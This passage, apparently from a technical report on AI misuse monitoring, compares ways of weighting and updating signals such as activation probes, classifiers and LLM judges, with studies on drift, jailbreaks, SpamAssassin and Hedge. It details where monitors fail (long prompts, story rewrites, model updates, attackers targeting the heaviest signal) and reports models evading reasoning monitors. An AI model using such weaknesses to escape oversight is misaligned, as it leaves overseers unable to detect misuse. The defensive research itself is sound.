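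They tried these rules on six language models that judged whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic and whether a summary was correct. The table gives the share of correct judgments.

| Task | Equal votes | Weights assuming independence | Weights allowing for dependence | With terms for pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Toxicity | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
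| Summaries | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

On relevance and toxicity, eight of the ten percentage points gained over equally weighted votes came from better weights and two from the pair terms. On summaries, each contributed half of the gain. These aggregators learned from the pattern of votes without labels, so the results do not show how well an aggregator fitted to labelled cases would perform.

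Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, is much more pessimistic about weighting. Nine language models from seven model families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one contradicts the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, which by a standard formula makes the nine votes worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

independent ones. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time on the main dataset, when independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Weighting each judge by its accuracy raised this to just 72.2%. Across four datasets, the established methods that gave stable results closed at most 11% of the gap. A method that used the correlations closed 21% of it on one dataset but did worse than a plain majority on another.

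Kohli's results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that the problem lies in the judges and that no weighting scheme can fix it. The judges' accuracies on the main dataset ranged only from 64% to 72%, so weighting by accuracy was nearly the same as weighting them equally. A weighted vote can also give all the weight to one judge. On another dataset, the best judge alone was right 84.2% of the time, against 77.7% for the majority, which closes 46% of the gap between majority voting and independent voting. Finding the best judge requires labelled cases, which a fitted aggregator already has, but relying on that judge only raises the panel to that judge's accuracy.

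### Curves, combinations and sequences

A weighted sum treats every unit of a signal alike, so a sixth warning on an account adds as much to the score as the first. An additive model replaces each weight with a curve:

score = *f*₁(*s*₁) + *f*₂(*s*₂) + … + *f*ₖ(*s*ₖ)

The first warning can then add a lot and the sixth almost nothing. The curves also correct for differences in scale. But one signal's contribution cannot depend on another's, so an additive model has the same trouble with the coursework example as a weighted sum.

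A small neural network can handle that example. It has a layer of hidden units, each of which computes a weighted sum of the signals and outputs zero if the sum is negative. If a signal counts as 1 when it fires and 0 when it does not, a unit that computes

max(0, probe + classifier − 1)

outputs 1 only when both fire. With weights of 6.6 on the probe, 8.4 on the classifier and −7.4 on this unit, a session scores 6.6 for the probe alone, 8.4 for the classifier alone and 7.6 for both, which is the correct order. The drawback is the number of values to fit. For ten signals, a weighted sum has 11 and a network with 32 hidden units has 385.

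Sequence models can use the order of events. They process the signals turn by turn and update a running list of numbers at each step, so they can distinguish a session where the monitored model stops refusing after the topic shifts from one where the same events happen in the opposite order. A fixed blend can do that only if somebody has already built a signal for it. Developers also use sequence models to produce individual signals. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a probe that feeds a language model's activations through a small recurrent network and updates a harm score at every token.

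A more flexible aggregator does not always perform better. In the crash study, a linear meta-learner reached an AUROC of 0.658, while an XGBoost meta-learner, which builds many decision trees, reached 0.619. The plain average of the six models scored 0.657 and their maximum 0.654. XGBoost also scored lower than the linear model in the study's two other comparisons. The study suggests that the simple methods scored so similarly because the six models' predictions were highly correlated.

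*Agent Safety From Within* (2026) detects harmful agent sessions from activations. It uses a frozen aggregator, with the same classifiers, weights and threshold across six benchmarks.

### Ten judges and simulated raters

*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of aggregator on the same scores. Ten language-model judges each rated answers for one quality, such as truthfulness, clarity or harmlessness, and the aggregators used these scores to predict an overall rating of each answer. They were trained on 1,600 answers and tested on another 400. Their accuracy was measured by R², the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions account for. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

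| Aggregator | R² |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 0.353 |
| Plain average of ten judges | 0.498 |
| Linear regression | 0.544 |
| Additive model | 0.575 |
| Small neural network | 0.578 |

Fitting raised R² by 0.08 at most, and part of that gain may not help a monitor. As the paper describes it, the linear regression rescaled the plain average or the best single judge rather than giving each judge its own weight. Rescaling can raise R², but it does not change which 200 sessions a monitor would send for review. The further rise from 0.544 to 0.575 does come from treating the judges individually. The neural network's extra 0.003 is too small to be meaningful with 400 test cases, so there is no sign here that combinations of judges mattered.

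The ratings were also simulated. A language model played 14 characters, including a child, a professor and a chief executive, and one character chosen at random rated each answer. When the target was the average rating of all 14, the additive model's R² rose to 0.695, so changing the labels made more difference than changing the aggregator. When Sprejer and colleagues distorted the judges' scoring scales, the plain average's R² fell by as much as 40%, and fitted aggregators held up better. However, the fitted aggregators performed worse when the labels were biased.

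The harmlessness judge was among the three judges that contributed least to the additive model, presumably because few of the simulated raters' opinions depended on harmlessness. This matters for safety because a fitted aggregator weights signals by how well they predict its training labels. If a dangerous kind of misuse rarely appears in those labels, the signal that detects it will get little weight, however accurate it is.

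### Better weights or better signals?

The largest reported gains from a learned aggregator in monitoring come from *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, the project whose hand-set blend did little better than guessing. Its benchmark, CRA-Bench, consists of artificial conversations in which the user sends eight messages. Each harmful conversation has a benign counterpart on a similar topic. The first version covers three kinds of attack and has 1,200 conversations, including 720 for training and 240 for testing.

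| Aggregator | AUROC, first version |
|---|---|
| Hand-set weights | 0.598 |
| Small neural network | 0.787 |
| Sequence model | 0.993 |
| Language model reading the transcript | 1.000 |

Learning how to combine signals explains only part of the rise in AUROC from 0.598 to 0.993, because the hand-set blend was poorly weighted. Its weights were 0.35 for drift from the user's stated purpose, 0.45 for sensitive information revealed and 0.20 for declining refusals. Dropping the drift signal raised its AUROC to 0.672. On a later version of the benchmark, with reworded text and five kinds of attack, a search over possible weights raised the blend's AUROC from 0.523 to 0.784. The best weights were 0, 0.05 and 0.95. One signal was useful and the other two mostly made the blend worse, and a fixed blend can take account of that as well.

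The sequence model also received five measurements per turn beyond the three signals, including the length of the response, the probability that the response was a refusal, and the score from an ordinary moderation filter. Nobody fitted a weighted sum to all eight inputs, so the comparison cannot separate the value of the sequence model from the value of its extra inputs.

Some of the model's score also came from the benchmark's stock phrases. Its AUROC fell from 0.993 to 0.829 when the researchers had a language model paraphrase the conversation templates and then retrained it on the result. The model has about 52,000 parameters, or 72 for every training conversation, and the researchers attribute the drop to memorised templates. A variant trained to ignore the type of attack scored 0.919 on both the original and paraphrased conversations, but both models did badly on some kinds of attack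 missing from their training data.

The failures of the simpler aggregators show why signals matter so much. On one kind of attack, which gathers private details about a person bit by bit, the hand-set blend and the small neural network both had an AUROC of 0.159, far worse than guessing. The benign counterparts discussed famous people such as Marie Curie and Alan Turing, and the software that detects names and places found more of them there than in the harmful conversations. More detected disclosure therefore meant less risk for this attack, but the blend assumed the opposite. The sequence model got these conversations right, as did the language model GPT-4o-mini, which read the text and had no training on the benchmark.

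The researchers treat the language model as an upper bound and consider it too slow and expensive to deploy. But at their estimate of $0.0003 per conversation, scoring 100,000 conversations a day would cost about $30. Agent sessions can be far longer and would cost more, and a delay of one to three seconds matters for blocking a reply. Neither cost nor speed looks decisive for choosing which sessions to review afterwards. An operator doing that would gain more from adding the language model's score as a signal than from a better way to combine the three existing signals.

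At the threshold meant to catch 90% of harmful conversations, even the sequence model flagged about 0.8% of benign ones, which would be roughly 800 false alarms a day in the invented service.

### SpamAssassin

Email filters have used fitted weights for much longer. SpamAssassin, an open-source spam filter, checks each message against hundreds of rules written by people. Each rule has a score, and the filter adds up the scores of the rules that match, so the total is a weighted sum of yes-or-no signals. By default, a message counts as spam when its total reaches 5 points.

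People wrote SpamAssassin's rules, but an algorithm set most of the scores. At first this was a genetic algorithm, which tries many sets of scores and keeps modifying and recombining the ones that make the fewest mistakes. From version 3.0.0, SpamAssassin used a perceptron, a single artificial neuron. *Fast SpamAssassin Score Learning Tool* (Stern, 2004) reported that the perceptron took about 15 seconds for a job that took the genetic algorithm several hours.

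The perceptron adds up the weights of the matching rules plus a constant, the bias, then treats the total as a logit and converts it to a probability. After each training message, it adjusts the weights of the rules that matched to reduce the error. By default it minimises the squared error, but with Stern's alternative setting, cross-entropy, it is essentially logistic regression. A message's probability of being spam exceeds one half when the weights of its matching rules add up to more than −bias. The last step multiplies each weight by −threshold/bias, which turns the weights into ordinary scores that reach the filter's threshold at exactly that point. Users see a list of points per rule and don't need to know how they were calculated.

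The developers did not let the algorithm choose any score it liked. In 2003, a bug report titled SpamAssassin's *Some negative scores too low in 2.50 evolved scores* objected that several "nice" rules, which recognise legitimate mail, had received scores between −5 and −6.6. These had worked well on the training mail, but a spammer who learned to imitate one such feature could cancel out a whole message's worth of evidence. Later guidelines from SpamAssassin set limits:

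- Rules that detect spam must have positive scores, and rules that detect legitimate mail must have negative ones.
- No rule should score above 5 points, so that no single match marks a message as spam.
- The maximum size of a rule's score depends on how reliably the rule separates spam from legitimate mail.
- Rules that match fewer than 0.01% of messages get a score of zero, because there is too little data to estimate anything better.

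A monitor could adopt the limits on sign and size almost unchanged, since its adversaries also look for ways to lower their scores. The limit on rare rules would be dangerous. In the invented service, that limit of 0.01% of sessions is ten a day, so a signal that fired on nine of the 20 harmful sessions and never on a benign one would get no weight. SpamAssassin's developers deal with such cases by setting the rule's score by hand and locking it. In version 3.2.0 they locked 70 rules and left 590 to the algorithm.

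SpamAssassin also had far more data than most monitors will. SpamAssassin's *Bug 6155* reports 1,022,294 spam messages and 271,617 legitimate ones for one later round of fitting. The invented service would have 7,300 labelled harmful sessions after a year, and only if reviewers found every one.

In *Combining Bayesian and Rule Score Learning* (2004), Seewald measured how much fitting the scores helped. The experiments used SpamAssassin 2.63, which includes a Bayesian filter that learns from a user's own mail which words suggest spam. The filter's output is added to the total score through a few extra rules. Seewald tested on 1,011 recent spam messages and on legitimate mail from three colleagues.

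| Version | Spam missed | Legitimate mail flagged, by mailbox |
|---|---|---|
| Default scores, no Bayesian filter | 64.7% | 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.8% |
| Default scores, trained Bayesian filter | 9.5% | 0.4%, 0.1%, 1.4% |
| Learned scores, Bayesian filter retrained on errors | 2.1%, 2.7%, 1.5% | 0.2%, 0.2%, 1.1% |

The last version has three figures for missed spam because Seewald fitted it separately for each mailbox. Training the Bayesian filter, which improves a signal without changing the scores, caught about 560 more of the 1,011 spam messages. Learning the scores and retraining the filter caught another 70 to 80, or between 70% and 85% of the remaining misses, with little change in false alarms.

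Another of Seewald's experiments kept the trained Bayesian filter fixed to isolate the effect of the scores. Scores learned from Seewald's own mailbox cut missed spam from 9.5% to about 2.1%, and flagged none of 109 legitimate messages in a test set from that mailbox. But on the colleagues' mail, the same scores flagged 2.7%, 1.3% and 1.1% of legitimate messages, a sharp rise in false alarms for two of the three. Part of the apparent gain therefore came from making the filter stricter for other people's mail. Seewald got the low rates in the table only after training on each colleague's own messages and retraining the Bayesian filter on its mistakes.

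More complicated learners improved little on linear regression. On Seewald's own test mail, the total error rate was 1.9% for linear regression, 1.7% for logistic regression, 1.6% for a decision tree and 1.2% for a support vector machine, compared with 8.6% for the default scores with the same Bayesian filter. Seewald chose linear regression, which had flagged no legitimate messages in that mailbox and whose weights could go straight into SpamAssassin's score file.

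## Why the best weights change, and the argument for updating them

The spam scores that Seewald learned from one mailbox caused many more false alarms in two colleagues' mailboxes, because their mail was different. A monitor's weights can also stop fitting its data over time. If engineers fit the weights to sessions from January, by June people may be using the model for other tasks, the company may have updated it, and attackers may have found new tricks. Changes like these, which alter what the signals mean, are called drift.

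### The argument for online weights

The case for replacing fixed weights with online ones has five premises:

1. The present weights miss a material number of harmful sessions that better weights would catch. An operator could refute this by finding the best weights in hindsight and showing that they catch hardly any more harm with the same number of reviews.
2. The best weights change during deployment. This is false if weights fitted to sessions from January do as well on new sessions in June as weights fitted to other sessions from June.
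3. Feedback reveals the change. This is false if the labels are too few, too late or too selective to show which weights have become better.
4. An algorithm can follow the change faster and more accurately than people who refit the weights on a schedule. This is false if weekly or monthly refits catch as much harm.
5. The gain outweighs the new failures that adaptation brings. A single bad failure could refute this, for example if an attacker taught the aggregator to ignore a signal.

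The argument needs all five premises. Someone who accepts only the first three has a reason to change the weights occasionally, but not to let an algorithm change them continually. Whether the first premise holds depends on the monitor. Equal weights are often hard to beat, but the hand-set weights in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* left a lot of room for improvement, though a single search for better weights was enough to achieve it.

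### When drift changes the best weights

A monitor can get much worse while its best weights stay the same. For two independent signals, each signal's best weight is proportional to its gap between harmful and benign sessions, so the best weights change only when the ratio of the two gaps changes.

The table applies this to the invented service. The old weights suit a probe with a gap of 2 and a classifier with a gap of 1.5. In every row, the operator resets the threshold to keep false alarms at 185 a day.

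| What changes | New gaps | Harmful sessions caught daily, old weights | Best new weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 and 1.5 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| The signals swap strengths | 1.5 and 2 | 6.2 | 6.9 |
| The probe loses half its strength | 1 and 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Both signals lose half their strength | 1 and 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| The probe stops working | 0 and 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.6 |

New weights recover all of the lost detection only when the signals swap strengths, and in that case keeping the old weights means missing less than one additional session a day. If the probe stops working, new weights triple the number of sessions caught, but repairing the probe would raise it from 0.5 to 6.9. A fall in detection is therefore weak evidence for the second premise. Stronger evidence would be that some signals lost more of their value than others.

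### Changed traffic

Google DeepMind's study of probes for Gemini gives such evidence. Kramár and colleagues tested their chosen probe and a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on several kinds of request for help with cyberattacks. The table shows the share of each kind that the probe and the language model missed.

| Kind of request | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Short and direct | 8.6% | 8.6% |
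| Inside a very long prompt | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Spread over several messages | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Altered with known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Rewritten as a story by another model | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe and the language model caught direct requests equally well, but the probe was better on known jailbreaks and the language model was better on stories. If attackers moved from known jailbreaks to stories, the best weights would probably shift from the probe towards the language model. The comparison is rough because the two had different false alarm rates (0.7% and 0.3% on ordinary coding prompts). Kramár and colleagues built these test sets separately instead of following live traffic, so the results show that the best weights could change but not how often they do.

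The study's largest failures had a better remedy than new weights. A simple probe that averages its score over all tokens missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of attacks inside long prompts. These prompts could contain around a million tokens, so a short harmful request hardly affected the average. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 10.0% of the short attacks and 87.9% of those inside long prompts.

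The team's chosen probe instead averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It missed just 3.0% of the long attacks, although the team had trained it only on short prompts. Training the attention probe on long prompts also worked, but made training 22 times as expensive. An online aggregator could have learned to give the broken probes less weight, but the redesign produced a probe that worked. If the problem is only prompt length, a frozen aggregator can also take length as an input and give the probe less weight on long prompts.

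Evidence from hospitals is mixed. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* applied a model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 to patients from 2017–2019. Per 100 patients, 11 of whom had sepsis, the model missed one more case and gave seven more false alarms than it had in the earlier period. *Predicting tigecycline-related adverse events in infected patients* found no significant difference between original and refitted models of an antibiotic's side effects (*p* = 0.243 for liver injury and 0.757 for clotting problems). But the newer test sets had only 380 and 114 patients, so the study could easily have missed moderate differences.

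### A changed model

Updating a model can also break a probe that reads its activations. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then updated the models without changing the probes. The 2,520 tests covered four kinds of probe, six layers and twelve kinds of update.

Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, reduced a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of tests. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of tests, depending on the method, and left about one probe in seven with an AUROC below 0.70. Across all updates, harmfulness probes lost a median of only 0.024 in AUROC, but their detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate fell by a median of 10 percentage points.

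The damage was also uneven, as the second premise requires. Probes for private information had a large drop in 57% of tests, harmfulness probes in 36%, and probes for whether the model would refuse in 8%. The best weights for a blend of these probes would probably change after an update.

Repairing the signal worked well here too. Duan ran the old and new models on the same unlabelled prompts and fitted a map that converted the new activations into their old form, so that the unchanged probes would work on them. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, by the fairly lenient standard of recovering half of the lost AUROC or bringing it above 0.70. The probes for private information far exceeded that standard, returning to an AUROC of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. The method needs no labels, but the operator must still have the old model.

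Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, report a far larger failure after adding random noise to the embeddings (lists of numbers representing a text) that a toxicity classifier reads. The classifier's AUROC fell from at least 0.85 to about 0.50, while its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. Their formula for Gaussian noise adds it separately to each of 896 dimensions, so at the stated strength of 0.02 the total noise is about 0.6 times the length of the embedding. That turns the embedding by roughly 30 degrees, although they describe the noise as tiny and equivalent to a turn of about one degree. Duan's tests of real updates are therefore a better guide to the size of the problem. The noise experiment does show that a broken classifier can remain confident, so an operator who tracks only average confidence may not notice the failure.

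Signals from the transcript can also change with the model. OpenAI reports that models in the GPT-6 Astra class could evade monitors that read their written reasoning, although the evidence comes largely from tests in which the models were told to try. According to the news site Forkast, monitoring based only on the model's actions worked better for Astra than for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, even though Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor. Weights that suited Sol could therefore give the reasoning monitor too much influence when applied to Astra.

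This is good evidence that the best weights can change, but weak evidence for changing them continually. An operator knows when it is about to update a model, so it can test the signals, repair them and refit the weights before release. An online aggregator would start adjusting its weights only after the new model was in use.

### Attackers who adapt

Attackers change their methods without warning. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign requests, dated from February to December 2023, for *JailbreaksOverTime*. A detector trained on the first month of data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

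The team then retrained the detector every week, using its own classifications of new prompts as labels. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, this cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%. This method worked as well as weekly retraining with human labels for all the earlier prompts. It depends on attacks changing gradually, so that the current detector still detects most of next week's jailbreaks and can be retrained on them.

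These results probably understate the problem for a monitor facing determined attackers. Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers neither knew about the detector nor designed attacks to evade it. An attacker who knows about a blend can test its signals and concentrate on fooling the one with the most weight. That signal's gap then shrinks while the others stay the same. This kind of drift calls for new weights, but the attacker can respond to those too.

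### Refitting on a schedule

An operator who expects drift can refit the weights every week or month, test the new weights, and freeze them until the next refit. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) distinguishes updating a model from monitoring its performance. Staff can watch for drift continuously without letting every new label change the weights.

The pace of drift limits how much an online algorithm can improve on weekly refits. If the fixed jailbreak detector got worse at a steady rate, its miss rate rose by about 0.14 percentage points each week. Weekly refits that fully corrected the decline would leave an average loss of about 0.07 points, and continual updating could recover no more than that. Sudden changes matter more. If the probe in the invented service stopped working just after a weekly refit, the old weights would miss about eight harmful sessions that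 new weights would have caught before the next refit. An engineer who noticed the failure could refit sooner.

The best evidence for continual updating comes from *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026), which reports 3,933 simulations using logistic regression, a method engineers might also use to fit a blend. Each simulation changed the relationship between inputs and labels partway through, and the table gives average accuracy after the change.

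| Data | Never updated | Refitted when a test detected drift | Refitted on a schedule | Updated after every case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 0.505 | 0.581 | 0.658 | 0.774 |
| Network intrusions | 0.287 | 0.712 | 0.844 | 0.960 |
| Loan defaults | 0.489 | 0.692 | 0.704 | 0.715 |

Updating after every case beat scheduled refitting by about 12 percentage points on the first two datasets and by one point on loans. Adding full refits to the case-by-case updates made no practical difference.

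Two features of the simulations favoured continual updating. The model received the correct label for every case immediately, whereas reviewers in the invented service label only 200 sessions out of 100,000. Dasari also allowed only 5, 10 or 20 refits per simulation, so scheduled refits were 500 to 10,000 labelled cases apart. At 200 reviews a day, that is two and a half days to seven weeks. Limiting refits makes sense for a large model, but a computer can refit a blend of ten signals in seconds, and most of the time goes into people checking each new version. Dasari did not test whether refitting every night would work as well as continual updating.

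On average, refitting only when a statistical test detected drift did worse than refitting on a schedule. The test often missed gradual changes. On a set of payment transactions of which 3.5% were fraudulent, its false alarms used up every allowed refit before the planned change in 51 of 54 trial settings. Harm in the invented service is 175 times rarer than fraud was in that set. In *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (2025), however, refits triggered by a different test did about as well as periodic ones, and periodic refits were much better on average than none.

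Sometimes a few refits give most of the gain from regular refitting. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) compares ways of maintaining a model of loan defaults from 2010 to 2018. A model trained on loans from before 2010 had an average AUROC of 0.608, and refitting it every year raised this to 0.661. A policy that refitted it only once in nine years reached 0.641, or about 60% of the gain. That result is somewhat optimistic, because Rahman and Tabassum chose the policy's trigger points using the same nine years. Some of the gain from refitting may also have come from training on more loans rather than from adapting to drift.

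A refit may not need many labels either. McKenzie and colleagues trained a probe on artificial conversations, then trained it further on samples from the test setting. As few as 32 samples, half of them high-stakes, improved the probe, and with more samples it outperformed the best prompted language model. Keeping the artificial data helped even with 256 real samples, although it helped less as their number grew. An operator with few new labels is therefore better off adding them to the old data than starting again.

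The invented service confirms 15 harmful sessions a day, so it could collect 16 harmful examples in just over a day, though only of kinds that its monitor already flags. A random sample would need about 80,000 sessions to find that many. The experiment improved a probe and did not fit weights for a blend, but a blend of a few signals has far fewer numbers to estimate than a probe does. For an operator with so few harmful examples, refitting the weights on a small sample and then freezing them is a strong alternative to an online aggregator.

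### New weights, a new threshold or a new signal

An operator should check the threshold first, because it is the easiest part to correct. Gao set thresholds meant to give a false alarm rate of at most 10% on an agent benchmark, but two activation-based monitors had rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on the test cases. If the test cases did not really differ from the cases used to set the threshold, the first monitor would have had only about a 0.2% chance of raising so many false alarms.

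Gao also gives a formula for the number of independent benign cases needed to set a threshold. To be 95% sure of keeping false alarms below a rate α, an operator needs at least

ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α)

cases. For the invented service's rate of 0.185%, that is about 1,620 sessions. Since nearly all sessions are benign, a random sample of unlabelled traffic would come very close, and the service could update its threshold every day without any feedback. A monitor that always sends its 200 highest scores to reviewers adjusts its threshold automatically.

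Moving the threshold cannot improve the ranking, and neither can recalibrating the final score with a single increasing curve. When Rahman and Tabassum recalibrated their loan model every year, its average calibration error fell from 0.035 to 0.026, but its AUROC stayed at 0.608. Recalibrating each signal separately before blending can improve the ranking, because it effectively changes the weights.

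If the ranking has worsened, the operator can test each signal separately on recent labelled cases. A signal that failed after a model update probably needs repair. If the signals still work but their relative strengths have changed, the operator can fit new weights and compare them with the old ones on recent cases not used for fitting, with the same number of reviews for both. If the monitor still catches too little with the best new weights, it needs a new signal.

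In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), a fraud detection study, refitting the model helped but did not stop its performance from declining. The F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 0.27 to 0.20 for the unchanged model and from 0.30 to 0.22 for the best refitted one. This may be because the inputs had become less informative, but F1 also tends to fall when fraud becomes rarer.

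Piet and colleagues built a signal to find unfamiliar jailbreaks. It separates the suspected jailbreak from the harmful question it accompanies, attaches the jailbreak to other questions that the model should refuse, and checks whether the model answers them. At a 1% false alarm rate, the signal missed 4.1% of successful jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% for the detector retrained weekly. But the signal caught some attacks with computer-generated suffixes that the detector missed, because it tests what a jailbreak does instead of whether it resembles earlier ones.

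## How online algorithms adjust weights from feedback

An online aggregator needs a rule for turning each new label into new weights. The usual starting point is Hedge, or exponential weights, an algorithm from the 1990s with a guarantee that holds even if an attacker chooses the sessions. Hedge works with several small monitors, such as a probe, a classifier and a warning count, each with its own threshold, so that each one either raises an alarm or stays silent. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) sets out the steps:

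1. Give every monitor a weight of 1.
2. Divide each weight by the total to get each monitor's share.
3. For the next session, pick one monitor at random, using the shares as probabilities, and follow its decision.
4. When the label arrives, give every monitor a loss, for example 1 if it was wrong about the session and 0 if it was right.
5. Multiply each monitor's weight by exp(−η × loss) and return to step 2.

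The step size η controls how much each error lowers a monitor's weight. Suppose three monitors each start with a weight of 1, η is 0.5, and one monitor gets the first session wrong. Its weight falls to 0.61 and the total falls to 2.61, so its share drops from 33% to 23%, while the other two rise to 38% each. If it makes ten errors and the others make none, its share falls to 0.3%.

### What the regret bound allows

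Hedge's guarantee limits its regret, which is its total loss minus the total loss of the monitor that was best in hindsight. For *K* monitors, *T* sessions and a step size of √(8 ln *K* / *T*), the expected regret is at most

√(*T* ln *K* / 2)

as *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) explains. The bound grows only with the square root of *T*, so the average regret per session shrinks towards zero.

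For one day in the invented service, with 100,000 sessions and three monitors, the regret bound is about 234 errors, or 0.23% of sessions. Only 20 sessions are harmful, so an aggregator that never raised an alarm would make 20 errors, and its regret could be at most 20. It would satisfy the bound while missing every harmful session.

Error count is also the wrong loss for Hedge to minimize. A monitor that fills the 200 review slots and catches 15 of the 20 harmful sessions makes 190 errors (185 false alarms and five misses). A monitor with a threshold so high that it never fires makes only 20, so Hedge would move its weight to that monitor.

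The step size behind this bound is small, about 0.0094. If one monitor missed all 20 harmful sessions and the other two made no errors, the bad monitor's share of the weight would fall only from 33% to 29% over the day.

Hedge also needs the loss of every monitor, including those it did not pick, so all of them have to run on every labelled session. Bandit algorithms need only the loss of the monitor they picked, but they learn more slowly. According to *On the Universal Near Optimality of Hedge in Combinatorial Settings* (2025), the regret of the bandit algorithm EXP3 grows with √(*KT*), while Hedge's grows with √(*T* ln *K*). For ten monitors, the first quantity is about twice the second. *Not-a-Bandit* (2025), which chooses among small models that draft text for a larger one, found that Hedge and its variants did better than bandits when every option's loss was available.

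### Charging more for a miss

An operator can give Hedge a better objective by giving a missed harmful session more weight than a false alarm. If a miss counts as much as *c* false alarms, the monitor that catches 15 harmful sessions has a daily loss of 185 + 5*c*, and the silent monitor has a loss of 20*c*. The useful monitor has the lower loss only if *c* is above about 12. If *c* is 20, its loss is 285 and the silent monitor's is 400.

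A larger penalty for misses does not strengthen the basic guarantee. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025) gives a version of the bound in which regret at the best step size grows in proportion to the largest possible loss. With *c* at 20, the bound on one day's regret rises from 234 to about 4,690 false alarms, which is still equivalent to 234 misses. Always staying silent adds a daily loss equivalent to 115 more false alarms than using the useful monitor, so the bound would take more than four years to rule it out.

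No algorithm can improve on the √(*T* ln *K*) growth rate in the worst case, but *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) points out that the bound is often too pessimistic. In monitoring, most sessions are so plainly harmless that every monitor stays silent. AdaHedge, a version of Hedge that sets its own step size, has a bound that takes advantage of this. Wang, Zhou and Dobriban (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization*, use it in the form

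√(*V* ln *K*) + *S*(4/3 ln *K* + 2)

*V* is the sum over all sessions of the squared difference between the highest and lowest loss among the monitors, so a session on which all the monitors agree adds nothing. *S* is the largest of these differences before squaring.

If three monitors each flag 200 sessions a day, they disagree on at most 600. With *c* at 20, the bound for one day is then about 166 false alarms. Silence has a loss 115 higher than the useful monitor's on that day, which is within the bound. By the end of the second day, the difference is 230 and the bound is only 207, so the sharper bound rules out permanent silence after two days instead of four years.

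All these bounds assume that every session gets a label. If reviewers label only 200 sessions a day, the guarantee covers those 200 and leaves out the harmful sessions that no monitor flagged.

### Choosing one monitor or learning a blend

An aggregator can use Hedge's shares to average the monitors' probabilities instead of picking one monitor at random. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) shows that, for some kinds of loss, regret then stays below (ln *K*)/η however many sessions there are. With cross-entropy, η can be 1, so the limit for three monitors is ln 3, or about 1.1.

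The probability that the aggregator gives to the whole sequence of labels is the average of the probabilities that the three monitors give to it, so it is at least a third of the best monitor's. The regret is the difference between the logarithms of these two probabilities, so it is at most ln 3, or about 1.1. If the best monitor gives a harmful session a probability of 0.5 and the aggregator gives it 0.05, that session alone adds 2.3 to the regret, and the aggregator would have to do better than that monitor on other sessions to stay within the limit.

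An operator can also start with unequal weights. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) notes that plain Hedge has no explicit safety guarantee relative to a chosen baseline, such as the blend a company already uses. But if an averaging aggregator includes the existing blend as one of its monitors and starts it with 90% of the weight, its regret relative to that blend is at most ln(1/0.9), or about 0.11.

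Over time, Hedge puts nearly all its weight on the best single monitor, even when the monitors complement each other and a blend would catch more. For example, with independent signals whose gaps are 2 and 1.5, the better signal alone catches 3.7 harmful sessions a day and equal weights catch 6.7. Even if Hedge worked perfectly, it would catch far fewer than a plain average. Giving Hedge fixed blends, such as 50/50, 60/40 and 70/30, as its monitors can avoid this problem. The bound depends on the logarithm of the number of options, *K*, so going from three options to eleven raises it only from 234 to 346.

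Online logistic regression learns the blend directly. After each label, it changes every weight by

η × (*y* − *p*) × *s*

where *y* is 1 for a harmful session and 0 for a benign one, *p* is the aggregator's probability and *s* is the signal's value. SpamAssassin's perceptron learned its scores in much the same way, although the developers froze them before release.

For the billing agent that copied customer passwords, the signals were 1.39 for the probe, 0.41 for the classifier and 2 for the account's earlier warnings, with weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. If the constant in the formula is −3, the probability of harm is 18%. If η is 0.1 and the reviewer labels the session harmful, the weights rise to 0.61, 0.43 and 0.46, and the constant rises slightly. The same session would then get a probability of 28%.

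The warning count gets the biggest increase only because its value is the largest. With ten warnings, the same error would have raised that weight about five times as much. Signals therefore need a common scale for online learning as much as for a fixed blend.

Exponentiated gradient applies Hedge's multiplication to a blend. It multiplies each weight by exp(η × (*y* − *p*) × *s*) and then rescales the weights to keep their total the same. In the billing example, the weights become 0.51, 0.37 and 0.32. The classifier's weight falls even though the classifier was right, because the other two signals pointed more strongly towards harm. Weights that start positive stay positive, so a rise in a signal can never lower the risk score. Logistic regression doesn't guarantee this unless the operator adds limits like SpamAssassin's.

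### Step size and a changing best monitor

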